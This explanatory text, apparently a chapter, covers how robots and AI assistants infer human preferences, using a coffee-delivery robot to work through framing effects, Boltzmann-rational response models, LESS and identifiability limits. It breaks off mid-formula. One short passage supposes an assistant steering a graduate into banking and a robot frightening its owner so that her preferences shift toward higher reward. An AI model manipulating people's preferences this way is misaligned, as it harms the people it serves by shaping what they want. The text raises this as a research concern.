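The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In the best-known example, from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and most of them chose the gamble.

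Answers to even a careful trade-off question can depend on how it is asked. In a study of road safety that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others did a matching task, in which they saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make them equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic argues that people who choose rely on whichever attribute seems more important, because it gives them a reason they can defend, whereas people who match have to weigh the quantities. Decision analysts' interviews depend heavily on matching. A robot that asks how many seconds of delay a person would accept for ten more centimetres of clearance may therefore learn something different from one that asks which route to take.

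Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already have, when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery or a new job. Other preferences are already settled, and someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years, for example, knows whether she takes milk.

A constructed preference may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they worked towards a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A robot that stores what its owner said while she was deciding may therefore be storing a temporary by-product of the decision.

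### What "I don't know" can mean

Suppose the robot asks its owner which route to take, and she hesitates or gives different answers on different days. She might have a preference but report it unreliably. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a participant in a 1951 experiment who was repeatedly offered a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. He never took it when the possible win was 5 or 7 cents and always took it at 16. In between, he sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize grew. His answers varied around some amount between 7 and 16 cents, and asking him more often would locate it more precisely.

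A person might not have formed a preference. In a study Slovic describes, people compared cleaner air with an upgraded computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer. Few people have had to weigh one against the other. Choosing brings to mind worthy reasons for clean air, while pricing brings to mind what computers cost. Repeating either question wouldn't resolve the conflict, because each pushes the answer in its own direction every time.

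A person might think hard about two options and still find them incomparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's first axiom, completeness, rules this out.

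Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish incomparability from indifference. For example, someone who can't choose between staying home and moving abroad might be offered an extra $100 in her first month abroad, which she would definitely welcome. If she had been indifferent, the $100 should settle the matter. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and no utility function can represent her position. The function would have to give staying the same score as leaving, both with and without the $100, even though leaving with the $100 must score higher than leaving without it.

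The improvement in this test has to be one she notices and values, unlike the single grain of sugar in the row of coffee cups. She also needs time to think, because someone who hasn't made up her mind yet would give the same response.

Finally, her preference may change, perhaps because of the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that influence people into particular careers because their designers had them treat those careers as best. If an assistant spends two years steering a graduate towards banking, she may come to sincerely prefer it, and her new preference would then make the advice seem right.

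The coffee robot could have the same incentive. Suppose H2 is true and the owner cares only about speed. The robot can then get a reward of at most 1, by taking route A. If it frightened her with stories of ruined keyboards until H1 became true, it could get 2 by taking route B. A robot that maximises reward according to whatever she ends up wanting would therefore gain by frightening her, at least if rewards under H1 and H2 share a scale, as the example assumes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that alignment can't be defined only as satisfying expressed preferences, because a system can also satisfy them by shaping what people come to want.

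A single hesitant answer could reflect any of these possibilities, but follow-up questions can help distinguish them. The robot can repeat the question, ask for the same preference in another form, offer a small improvement to one route, or ask again a week later without mentioning the subject in between. Each of these requires some patience from the owner.

### The argument against aiming at preferences

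Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use such cases to argue against what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. On this approach, people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person or people it serves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with the claim that preferences derive from reasons and values. The robot can know that the owner prefers route B to route A without knowing why. If she doesn't want to damage other people's property, and the laptop belongs to her employer, the robot should be just as careful around a pile of borrowed books. If she only dreads losing a day's work, it doesn't need to take that care with the books. Her past choices are consistent with both explanations. The researchers suggest modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by separate standards,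 such as safety or promptness, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

In response to the objection that a weighted sum of features already combines separate standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many standards are too complicated to treat as measured quantities. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

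The next premise is that people can't always put their values on one scale. The would-be migrant is an example, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. If so, a utility function can at best approximate what a person prefers.

Such gaps can leave a person open to exploitation, which is one argument that a rational person would fill them. Suppose the migrant has an offer to leave with the extra $100. She has no preference between that and staying, so she agrees to swap it for staying. She also has no preference between staying and leaving without the $100, so she swaps again, and has lost $100 for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that she can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without filling the gaps in her preferences.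 It also makes her choice between two options depend on what she gave up earlier, which some philosophers regard as irrational.

A further premise is that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences deserve pursuit. Someone may ask in anger for help with hurting a colleague, and someone else may want little because she has never had the chance of more. Preferences also vary with the situation, depend on other people's preferences, and change over time. When a person's preferences this year conflict with last year's, neither set determines which one an assistant should serve.

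Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do, and that the system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general assistant, those standards are the ideal of a good assistant agreed on by the people it affects, though these people may disagree. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. It would help the migrant understand her options without picking one for her, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf. If a visitor left a laptop on the table, a good assistant would move the coffee around it without first learning the visitor's preferences.

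They add that much of the training of language models already works this way. Human raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally would enjoy it.

Some of these premises support the conclusion better than others. Because preferences are incomplete and change over time, there is good reason to give up on a single fixed utility function, but an agent could still try to satisfy preferences that are incomplete or that hold only at a particular time. The move from preferences to norms depends mostly on the moral claim that some preferences don't deserve to be served. If developers find norms by asking people, framing can affect those answers too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers in order to help, so their proposal still requires elicitation.

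### Reflective preferences and local models

Some researchers would keep preferences as the target but correct them first. On this view, an agent should serve the preferences a person would have with accurate information and enough time to reflect. If the owner asks for route A because she wrongly believes her laptop is waterproof, the robot should take route B or at least tell her she is mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, since many changes of mind come from learning something.

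Interviews that Lichtenstein and Slovic held after their third experiment give a little evidence about how reflection affects preference reversals. They explained the inconsistency to the eleven participants who had shown reversals. Six soon changed an answer, three changed one only after hearing how a dealer could exploit them, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The interviewer's comments became more and more directive when someone resisted, so it's hard to tell whether the nine who changed an answer did so because they had reflected or because they gave in. Making the answers consistent also doesn't show which of the two original answers was the mistake.

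Asking what a person would want on reflection helps less when her values change. For example, someone may take up opera in order to come to appreciate it. She may be equally well informed before and after the change, so an agent that asks what she would want on reflection still needs to know whether to consider the reflection of her earlier or later self.

Slovic's account of how people construct preferences suggests a more modest use of reflection. He quotes a proposal that survey designers should act as "architects" who help people build a defensible view, not as archaeologists who uncover one. An agent could do the same by laying out the relevant considerations before it asks for a preference. But it would then be helping to form the preference it measures, so it would need some limit on how much it may influence the person.

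Much of this may not matter for an errand such as fetching coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. In such cases people will usually trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. The experiments give this view some support. Loomes and Pogrebna found that choices of one kind were mostly consistent, and a daily errand provides the repetition and feedback that helped to remove preference reversals in experimental markets.

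However, a model that is good enough for one task may be useless for another. Weights learned from questions about coffee are poor evidence about how the robot should move around a sleeping baby. This reply also doesn't cover an assistant that manages someone's calendar, money and correspondence for years, because its task has no clear limits and its advice could change what the person wants over that time.

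### What the probabilities are about

The robot in the coffee example starts with a probability of 0.5 for H1. What that number refers to depends on which of these views is right.

| View | What the distribution ranges over | What 0.5 for H1 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference, noisy answers | Single reward functions | An even chance that she already cares about the laptop |
| Preference constructed in answering | Ways in which a question and its wording lead to an answer | An even chance that she will favour the laptop if the robot asks in this way |
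| Incomparable options | Sets of reward functions | An even chance that H1 alone describes her, with the rest shared between H2 alone and both together |
| Changing preferences | Sequences of reward functions over time, given what the agent does | An even chance that she will care when the coffee arrives, if the robot doesn't try to influence her |
| Reflective preferences | The reward functions she would have after a stated process of learning and reflection | An even chance that she would care once she knew what a spill could do |
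| Standards for a role | Standards for a good assistant, along with her values and preferences | One input to the question of whether a good assistant would risk the laptop |
| Local model | Reward functions for one kind of task | An even chance that the laptop matters to her on coffee runs |

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues' method of learning from comparisons combines the first and last of these, because it estimates one reward function for one task. This is sensible for route planning, provided that the questions all take the same form and nobody reuses the answers elsewhere.

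The same weights can describe either rival hypotheses about the owner's preferences or a set that she holds together, so the two are easy to confuse. If (2, 0) and (0, 1) are rival hypotheses, one of them is wrong, and a good question will help to show which. If the owner holds both, she prefers one route to another only when both favour it. She then has no preference between A and B, and more questions won't produce one. A robot built for rival hypotheses would keep asking, and might eventually mistake a run of arbitrary answers for evidence of what she wants.

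## How an answer becomes evidence about a preference

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a settled preference, either H1 or H2, and the robot asks her which route to take. She picks route B. If people never made mistakes, this answer would show that her preference is H1, because only H1 gives route B the higher reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe this strict reading as a constraint. The robot keeps only the reward functions under which the chosen option scores at least as high as the alternatives. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side.

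Under the strict reading, if the owner cares about speed but presses the wrong button, the robot permanently rules out the owner's true preference. The strict reading also treats every answer as equally reliable. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that asks whether you would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Hardly anyone can tell the difference, so the answer is nearly random, yet the strict reading would use it to rule out half of the possible speeds. To update by degrees instead of ruling hypotheses out, Bayes' rule needs the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, which a response model supplies.

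### From rewards to choice probabilities

The most common response model goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. His choice axiom of 1959 implies that every option has a positive desirability, v, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. For two routes, that makes the probability of B equal to v(B) / (v(A) + v(B)). Rewards can't serve as desirabilities directly because they may be zero or negative. Raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of the reward solves this, since the result is always positive. With a multiplier β (beta) on the reward, the formula becomes:

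P(B chosen) = exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for paired comparisons in 1952. Roboticists use the same formula for longer lists, with one term in the denominator for each option, and call it Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person usually picks the best option, sometimes a slightly worse one, and seldom a terrible one.

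Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR(B)) gives an equivalent form:

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so it makes no difference where a utility function's zero is set. With linear rewards, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* writes that difference as the weights times the difference in features. Any feature that has the same value for both routes therefore cancels out, and the answer carries no information about its weight. For example, if both routes deliver the coffee, the owner's choice between them can't show how much she wants coffee.

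### The coffee robot's update

With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities that the owner picks route B:

- Under H1, B earns 2 and A earns 0, so P(B) = exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88.
- Under H2, B earns 0 and A earns 1, so P(B) = exp(0) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 1 / 3.72 = 0.27.

Each hypothesis starts with probability 0.5. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for H1 and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for H2, which add up to 0.575. Dividing each product by this sum gives the updated probabilities, so one answer raises H1 from 0.50 to 0.77 and lowers H2 from 0.50 to 0.23.

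If she had picked route A, the probability of H1 would have fallen to 0.14, a bigger change than B produced. A is stronger evidence because the owner is less likely to pick it by mistake. An owner who cares about the laptop has 2 at stake and would pick A only 12% of the time, whereas an owner who cares about speed has only 1 at stake and would pick B by mistake 27% of the time.

A second "B" would raise the probability of H1 to 0.91, provided she thought the question through again. If she just repeated her first answer, the robot would be counting the same evidence twice.

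The multiplier β represents how reliably the person's answers follow her preferences. At β = 0, she answers at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that she chooses the option she prefers approaches 1, which matches the strict reading.

| β | P(B) under H1 | P(B) under H2 | H1 after one answer "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
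| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same answer from the same person can count as anything from no evidence to proof of a preference, depending on a number someone chose before the conversation started.

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential form. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose we know only that someone's choices earn, on average, an amount ε (epsilon) less than the best option would. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least information beyond what we know. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. When ε is zero, β is infinite. As ε grows, β falls, and it becomes negative if the person's choices are worse than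 random.

This argument is about how to model a person when we know only her average error, and it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow the curve. It also makes β harder to interpret than the word "reliability" suggests. At β = 1, the coffee owner falls short of the best route by an average of 0.24 out of a possible 2 under H1, and 0.27 out of a possible 1 under H2. The same β therefore describes a fairly careful person under H1 and a rather careless one under H2.

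### Demonstrations

Instead of asking, the robot could let the owner guide its arm to show what she wants. The response model keeps its form, but the options are now all the trajectories she could have demonstrated:

P(ξ demonstrated) = exp(βR(ξ)) / (sum of exp(βR(ξ′)) over every possible trajectory ξ′)

A demonstration can reveal more than a choice between two routes because the person selects it from far more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal shows only what the person thinks of walking on the rug. A demonstration that ends at the goal also shows that she wants to get there, since she could have stopped anywhere.

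The denominator is hard to compute because nobody can add up every path that a seven-jointed arm might take. Most methods therefore approximate the sum, for example with a sample of trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the belief after demonstrations keeps only the numerator, which is quick to compute but can distort the belief. If A and B were the only routes, a demonstration of B would move the probability of H1 to 0.88 instead of 0.77, and a demonstration of A would move it to 0.27 instead of 0.14. Both errors favour H1 only because its rewards are larger.

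The error shrinks as β does. Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, compared with the equivalent of 1 in their model of choices. They had reason to be cautious, because many of the 15 people who steered a real robot arm from a keyboard struggled to control it. In simulations of the same kind of arm, learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and the extra ones moved the belief further from the true weights. The Boltzmann model treats errors as random scatter that averages out. If the errors are all biased in the same direction, each further demonstration concentrates the robot's belief more tightly on the wrong weights.

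### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People also push robots away, switch them off and tell them what to do. Jeon and colleagues interpret all of these as "reward-rational choice", an approximately rational choice from a set of options, many of which the person never sees listed. For a robot to learn from a new kind of feedback, an engineer has to specify the option set and a grounding function that translates each option into robot behaviour, because a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own.

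| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option means in robot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory the robot could follow | That trajectory |
| Physical correction | Any push on the arm at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Staying put for the rest of the task, or finishing the planned trajectory |
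| Instruction in words | Any instruction that suits the task | An even mixture of all the trajectories that fit the words |

The physical correction shows why grounding takes some work. The owner pushes the arm at one instant, moving it perhaps ten centimetres away from the laptop, but she presumably doesn't want a sudden kink in the path at that point. The robot therefore finds the trajectory closest to its original plan that starts and ends in the same places and passes through the position she pushed the arm to. With a suitable measure of closeness, the change spreads smoothly along the path. The robot then compares this trajectory's reward with the rewards of the trajectories that other pushes would have produced.

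Switching the robot off can also be informative. Suppose the robot is on route A and the owner switches it off just before it reaches the laptop. Keeping the laptop safe is worth 2 under H1 and 0 under H2, but losing the coffee subtracts 1 under both. Switching off is therefore worth 1 under H1 and −1 under H2, while letting the robot continue is worth 0 under H1 and 1 under H2. With β = 1, she switches it off with probability 0.73 under H1 and 0.12 under H2, so the probability of H1 rises from 0.50 to 0.86. This is a larger increase than an answer to a question produced, because she gave up her coffee to protect the laptop.

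A robot that treats an instruction as a choice considers what the person could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this perfectly, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the formula is equivalent to one of their standard models of it, the rational speech acts model.

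The same reasoning can lead a robot to draw the wrong conclusion from what people leave out. Suppose the owner could say "stay clear of the laptop", which only route B satisfies, "be quick", which only route A satisfies, or "bring me the coffee", which fits both. If H1 is true, the bare request is worth 1 on average, and she makes it with probability 0.24. If H2 is true, it is worth 0.5, and the probability is 0.31. Hearing "bring me the coffee" would lower the probability of H1 from 0.50 to 0.44, because the robot assumes that an owner who cared about the laptop would probably have mentioned it. Yet people who care about their laptops routinely ask for coffee without saying so. If she never thought of the warning, the bare request was her only option, and hearing it should have left the probability of H1 at 0.50. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options a person chose from are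 unseen, an engineer can get them wrong, and the robot may then learn a worse reward.

The scheme also covers several other kinds of behaviour. Experiments suggest that people who praise or scold a robot judge it against what they expected, so "bad" means that the expected behaviour would have been better. An untrodden carpet suggests that people have been walking around it. A reward function written by an engineer counts as a choice among those she might have written. If the owner switches the arm off when she could have nudged it, that choice of feedback is also evidence about what she wants.

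Different kinds of feedback combine the same way as repeated answers, but each kind gets its own β, so an unsteady demonstration needn't count as much as a clear answer.

### Too many similar routes

Luce's formula has long been known to give too much total probability to options that are near copies of each other. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) describe a person who can walk to a goal by a path on the left or an equally good one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more paths on the right, hardly different from the first, the model gives each of the four 0.25. This halves the chance of going left, although the left-hand path hasn't changed.

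This is a bigger problem for learning than for prediction, because the strength of the evidence comes to depend on how many near copies each option has. If the owner demonstrates route B and the only other route is A, the probability of H1 rises to 0.77. If there are also two routes practically the same as B, the probability is only 0.65, because she was less likely to show any one of the three similar routes. If the two extra routes resemble A instead, it is 0.87. Her behaviour and preferences are the same in all three cases. This problem is constant for robot arms, because their possible movements form a continuum, and some regions of it contain many more similar trajectories than others.

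Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction with people recruited online. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle and chose a path around it. Some saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. Others saw the same left-hand path and three good ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's exp(R) by the sum of its similarities to all trajectories, which measures how crowded its surroundings are. Similarity decreases with distance between feature values. Three identical paths therefore count as one, and the coffee robot's posterior returns to 0.77 regardless of any duplicates added. In the experiment, the observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the 47.5% that LESS predicted. However, only 37 people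 saw the four-path version, so the study is stronger evidence against Boltzmann than for LESS.

The researchers also had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and in one task they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the researchers tested whether the posterior stayed the same when the robot approximated the denominator with different random samples of trajectories. When the robot learned from single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than Boltzmann with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. These results measure only consistency, so they don't show which model learned what people wanted.

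A drawback of LESS is that the robot has to determine what makes two trajectories similar, so a missing feature can distort the response model as well as the reward. In simulations with two features hidden from the robot, LESS still did better than Boltzmann inference, but Bobu and colleagues advise taking this "with a grain of salt". The simulated people in those tests followed LESS, and Boltzmann inference did better when they followed the Boltzmann model instead.

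### Reliability differs between people and questions

Using one β for all users assumes that they are equally reliable. Someone who is distracted or new to robots will presumably make more mistakes than someone who answers such questions every day. Reliability can also vary from one question to the next in ways the gap between the rewards doesn't capture. One participant in Bıyık and colleagues' study may have had a firm preference between colliding and not colliding, but she found it tricky to work out what she was being asked to compare in the pairs of trajectories and wanted to be told which one avoided collisions better.

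A robot can't use a person's choices alone to separate β from the size of her rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A careful person who cares mildly can therefore answer the same way as a careless person who cares a great deal. Bıyık and colleagues require the vector of weights to have a length of at most 1, rather than exactly 1, so smaller weights can represent a less reliable person. The robot can then predict her answers well but underestimate how much the outcomes matter to her.

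The rewards in the coffee example are fixed, so β can be learned there. Suppose the robot considers β = 0.5 and β = 2 equally likely, asks the same question on two days, and hears "B" and then "A". A reliable person would rarely contradict herself, so the probability that β is 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.78. The contradiction also lowers the probability of H1 from 0.50 to 0.39, because people make more mistakes when the options' rewards are closer together, as they are under H2. Learning β adds an unknown for every person, and possibly for every kind of question, and the robot needs more answers to estimate it.

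Some researchers instead simplify the response model to save computing time. *Batch Active Learning* replaces the S-shaped curve with one that equals 1 when the weights agree with the answer and falls exponentially when they don't. This makes sampling from the posterior faster. In the coffee example, the answer "B" then moves H1 to 0.73 instead of 0.77, because the larger gap under H1 no longer counts as extra evidence for it.

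### Letting people say how sure they are

A forced choice hides hesitation. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", and a number δ (delta) for the smallest difference that the person can notice. The probability of choosing B becomes:

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

The formula for A is the same with A and B swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. At δ = 0 that remainder is zero, and the model reduces to the ordinary one. Bıyık and colleagues use δ = 1. With that value, the coffee owner answers "B" with probability 0.73 under H1 and 0.12 under H2, so a "B" raises the probability of H1 to 0.86, compared with 0.77 in the ordinary model. The "B" is stronger evidence here because an owner who was unsure could have answered "about equal". That answer has probability 0.22 under H1 and 0.38 under H2, so it lowers the probability of H1 to 0.37. It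 favours H2 because the two options are closer in value under H2.

Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, ask for more detail. In their example, a robot learns how to pass a cup of coffee over Alice's table. One trajectory might spill it on her keyboard and the other on her headphones. She values both, and hesitantly picks the one that endangers the headphones. A robot that records only her choice may conclude that passing over headphones is fine. In their system, each choice comes with one of four ratings, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". The rating sets the amount of noise, u, in the response model:

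P(B chosen) = Φ((R(B) − R(A)) / u)

Φ is the normal distribution's S-shaped curve, which closely resembles the Boltzmann curve. If we set u to 1 for a confident answer and 3 for an uncertain one, a confident "B" raises the probability of H1 in the coffee example from 0.50 to 0.86, and an uncertain "B" raises it to 0.67.

People mean different things by "confident", so Peng and colleagues calibrate the confidence scale for each user. They show the person pairs of options with made-up reward values, ask her to imagine that the values are her own, and record how confident she would feel about each choice. They report more accurate predictions than three competing methods in three simulated tasks. The method requires a calibration session and a second question after every choice.

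Their formula uses the rating only to weight the choice, so an uncertain "B" still favours H1, but less strongly than a confident one. Under the "about equal" model, hesitation favours H2, because an owner with a lot at stake would have been less likely to hesitate. For an uncertain rating to favour H2 as well, the robot would need to model how likely each rating is under each hypothesis, in addition to how likely each choice is.

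Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to reliability. A robot couldn't have used the confidence ratings from the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study to tell which of their choices to discount.

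## What human choices cannot reveal

Each answer from the coffee robot's owner shifts the robot's probabilities, but in three cases even many answers won't settle what she wants. Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices. A preference for one route can look the same as a mistaken belief about the other. And if her real preference isn't among the robot's hypotheses, further answers can make the robot more confident in a wrong one.

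### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the owner always picks route B, and the robot assumes that people never choose a worse option over a better one. Caring about the laptop would explain her choices, but so would a reward function that gives every route zero, since no route is then worse than any other. Under the Boltzmann model, however, the all-zero reward makes each choice a coin toss, so ten "B"s in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, compared with 0.28 under H1. Her choices therefore favor H1 over the all-zero reward by 288 to 1.

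The Boltzmann model doesn't help with potential-based shaping, which changes the reward for individual steps without changing which behaviour is best. An engineer assigns each place a number called its potential, written ψ (psi). A step then earns its old reward, plus the potential of the place it leads to, minus the potential of the place it leaves:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Here s and s′ are the robot's situation before and after the step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, which is below 1 if later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ = 1, that the laptop table on route A has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, and that route B earns its total of 2 under H1 in two equal steps.

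| Step | Reward under H1 | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, kitchen to laptop table | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| Route A, laptop table to desk | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Route A, total | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route B, kitchen to window | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B, window to desk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B, total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The shaped reward adds 5 for approaching the laptop and subtracts 5 for leaving it. The totals are the same as before, so the robot could not learn which column describes the owner from any number of choices between these routes. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which behaviour is best, provided that the potential is the same wherever the task can end. They wanted a safe way to give learning agents hints during a task.

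The difference matters when the robot uses the learned reward for a different errand. If the new errand can end at the laptop table, the shaped reward gives 5 for leaving the coffee beside the laptop, which is more than it gives for route B. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to imitate someone, but not if it is to find out what they want.

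Choices of a different kind can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues showing that combining a person's behaviour in several environments narrows down the possible rewards. For the coffee robot, one errand where the owner could have the cup left at the laptop table would be more informative than another hundred choices between A and B.

### Preferences and mistakes

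Watching someone in more environments doesn't help if nobody knows how well she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and errors. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, several pairs explain an owner who always picks route B:

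- She prefers B and chooses well.
- She prefers A and always chooses the worse option.
- She has no preference and picks B out of habit.
- Her only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what she in fact does.

Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The Boltzmann formula already allows the second pair on the list, because the probability of "B" depends on β(R(B) − R(A)), which stays the same if both β and the rewards change sign. Roboticists rule this out by assuming that β is positive, but none of the owner's answers supports it.

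An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour. A program for the pair therefore needs only a few more lines to become a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
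2. The habit explanation and the "do what she does" explanation take only a few lines to construct from the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite also takes a few lines. The true explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible explanation has to include more than the behaviour, because it must say which choices were mistakes and how large they were. That makes it more complex than the explanations in step 2.

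As an example of the detail step 4 requires, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which the extra lines are few. Step 4 is only a conjecture. The evidence for it is that philosophers and economists have not found a simple rule for separating values from errors, and that cultures disagree about what counts as rational. But even without step 4, simplicity is not enough to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an earlier theorem that, whatever an agent does without any information about the reward, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at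 least half of the worst possible amount.

People don't treat each other this way. If a friend always takes the long way round a laptop, we don't wonder whether she secretly wants to ruin it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few weak ones, with enough data, would let us infer a person's preferences.

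A weak assumption can rule out many explanations of a person's choices. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner would rather have coffee in the cup than on the floor, and that she is about as good at choosing between routes as between those two outcomes. If she asks for the coffee in the cup, the robot can discard the theory that she always picks the worse option. The assumption is hardly controversial, but it comes from an engineer rather than from the owner's behaviour.

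Looking inside the person's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other. If we could inspect the procedure she used, we could see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. With a human brain, though, we would first have to work out what each part of the procedure represents.

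### What choices under uncertainty can reveal

In a more ordinary version of the problem, an owner takes the long route because she misjudges the risk of a spill. However, Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that in one setting, uncertainty about outcomes makes preferences easier to infer.

Some decisions are one-off, yes-or-no choices where one answer would turn out to be right. For example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack without knowing whether the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c, so the probability at which the doctor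 starts to treat reveals how she weighs the two mistakes.

The coffee owner's decision has the same form if she sees how full the cup is before choosing a route. Suppose she sends the robot by route A when the risk of a spill there is 2% or 8%, and by route B when it is 12% or 30%. Her threshold c lies between 0.08 and 0.12, so a ruined laptop is between 7 and 12 times as bad for her as a needless detour. If every cup had either a sealed lid or a hole in it, she would choose route A for the sealed cups and route B for the leaking ones, whatever c was. The robot would then learn nothing about the trade-off from her choices, however many it observed.

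Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough. To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ (here δ is the allowed chance of failure), the observer needs at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

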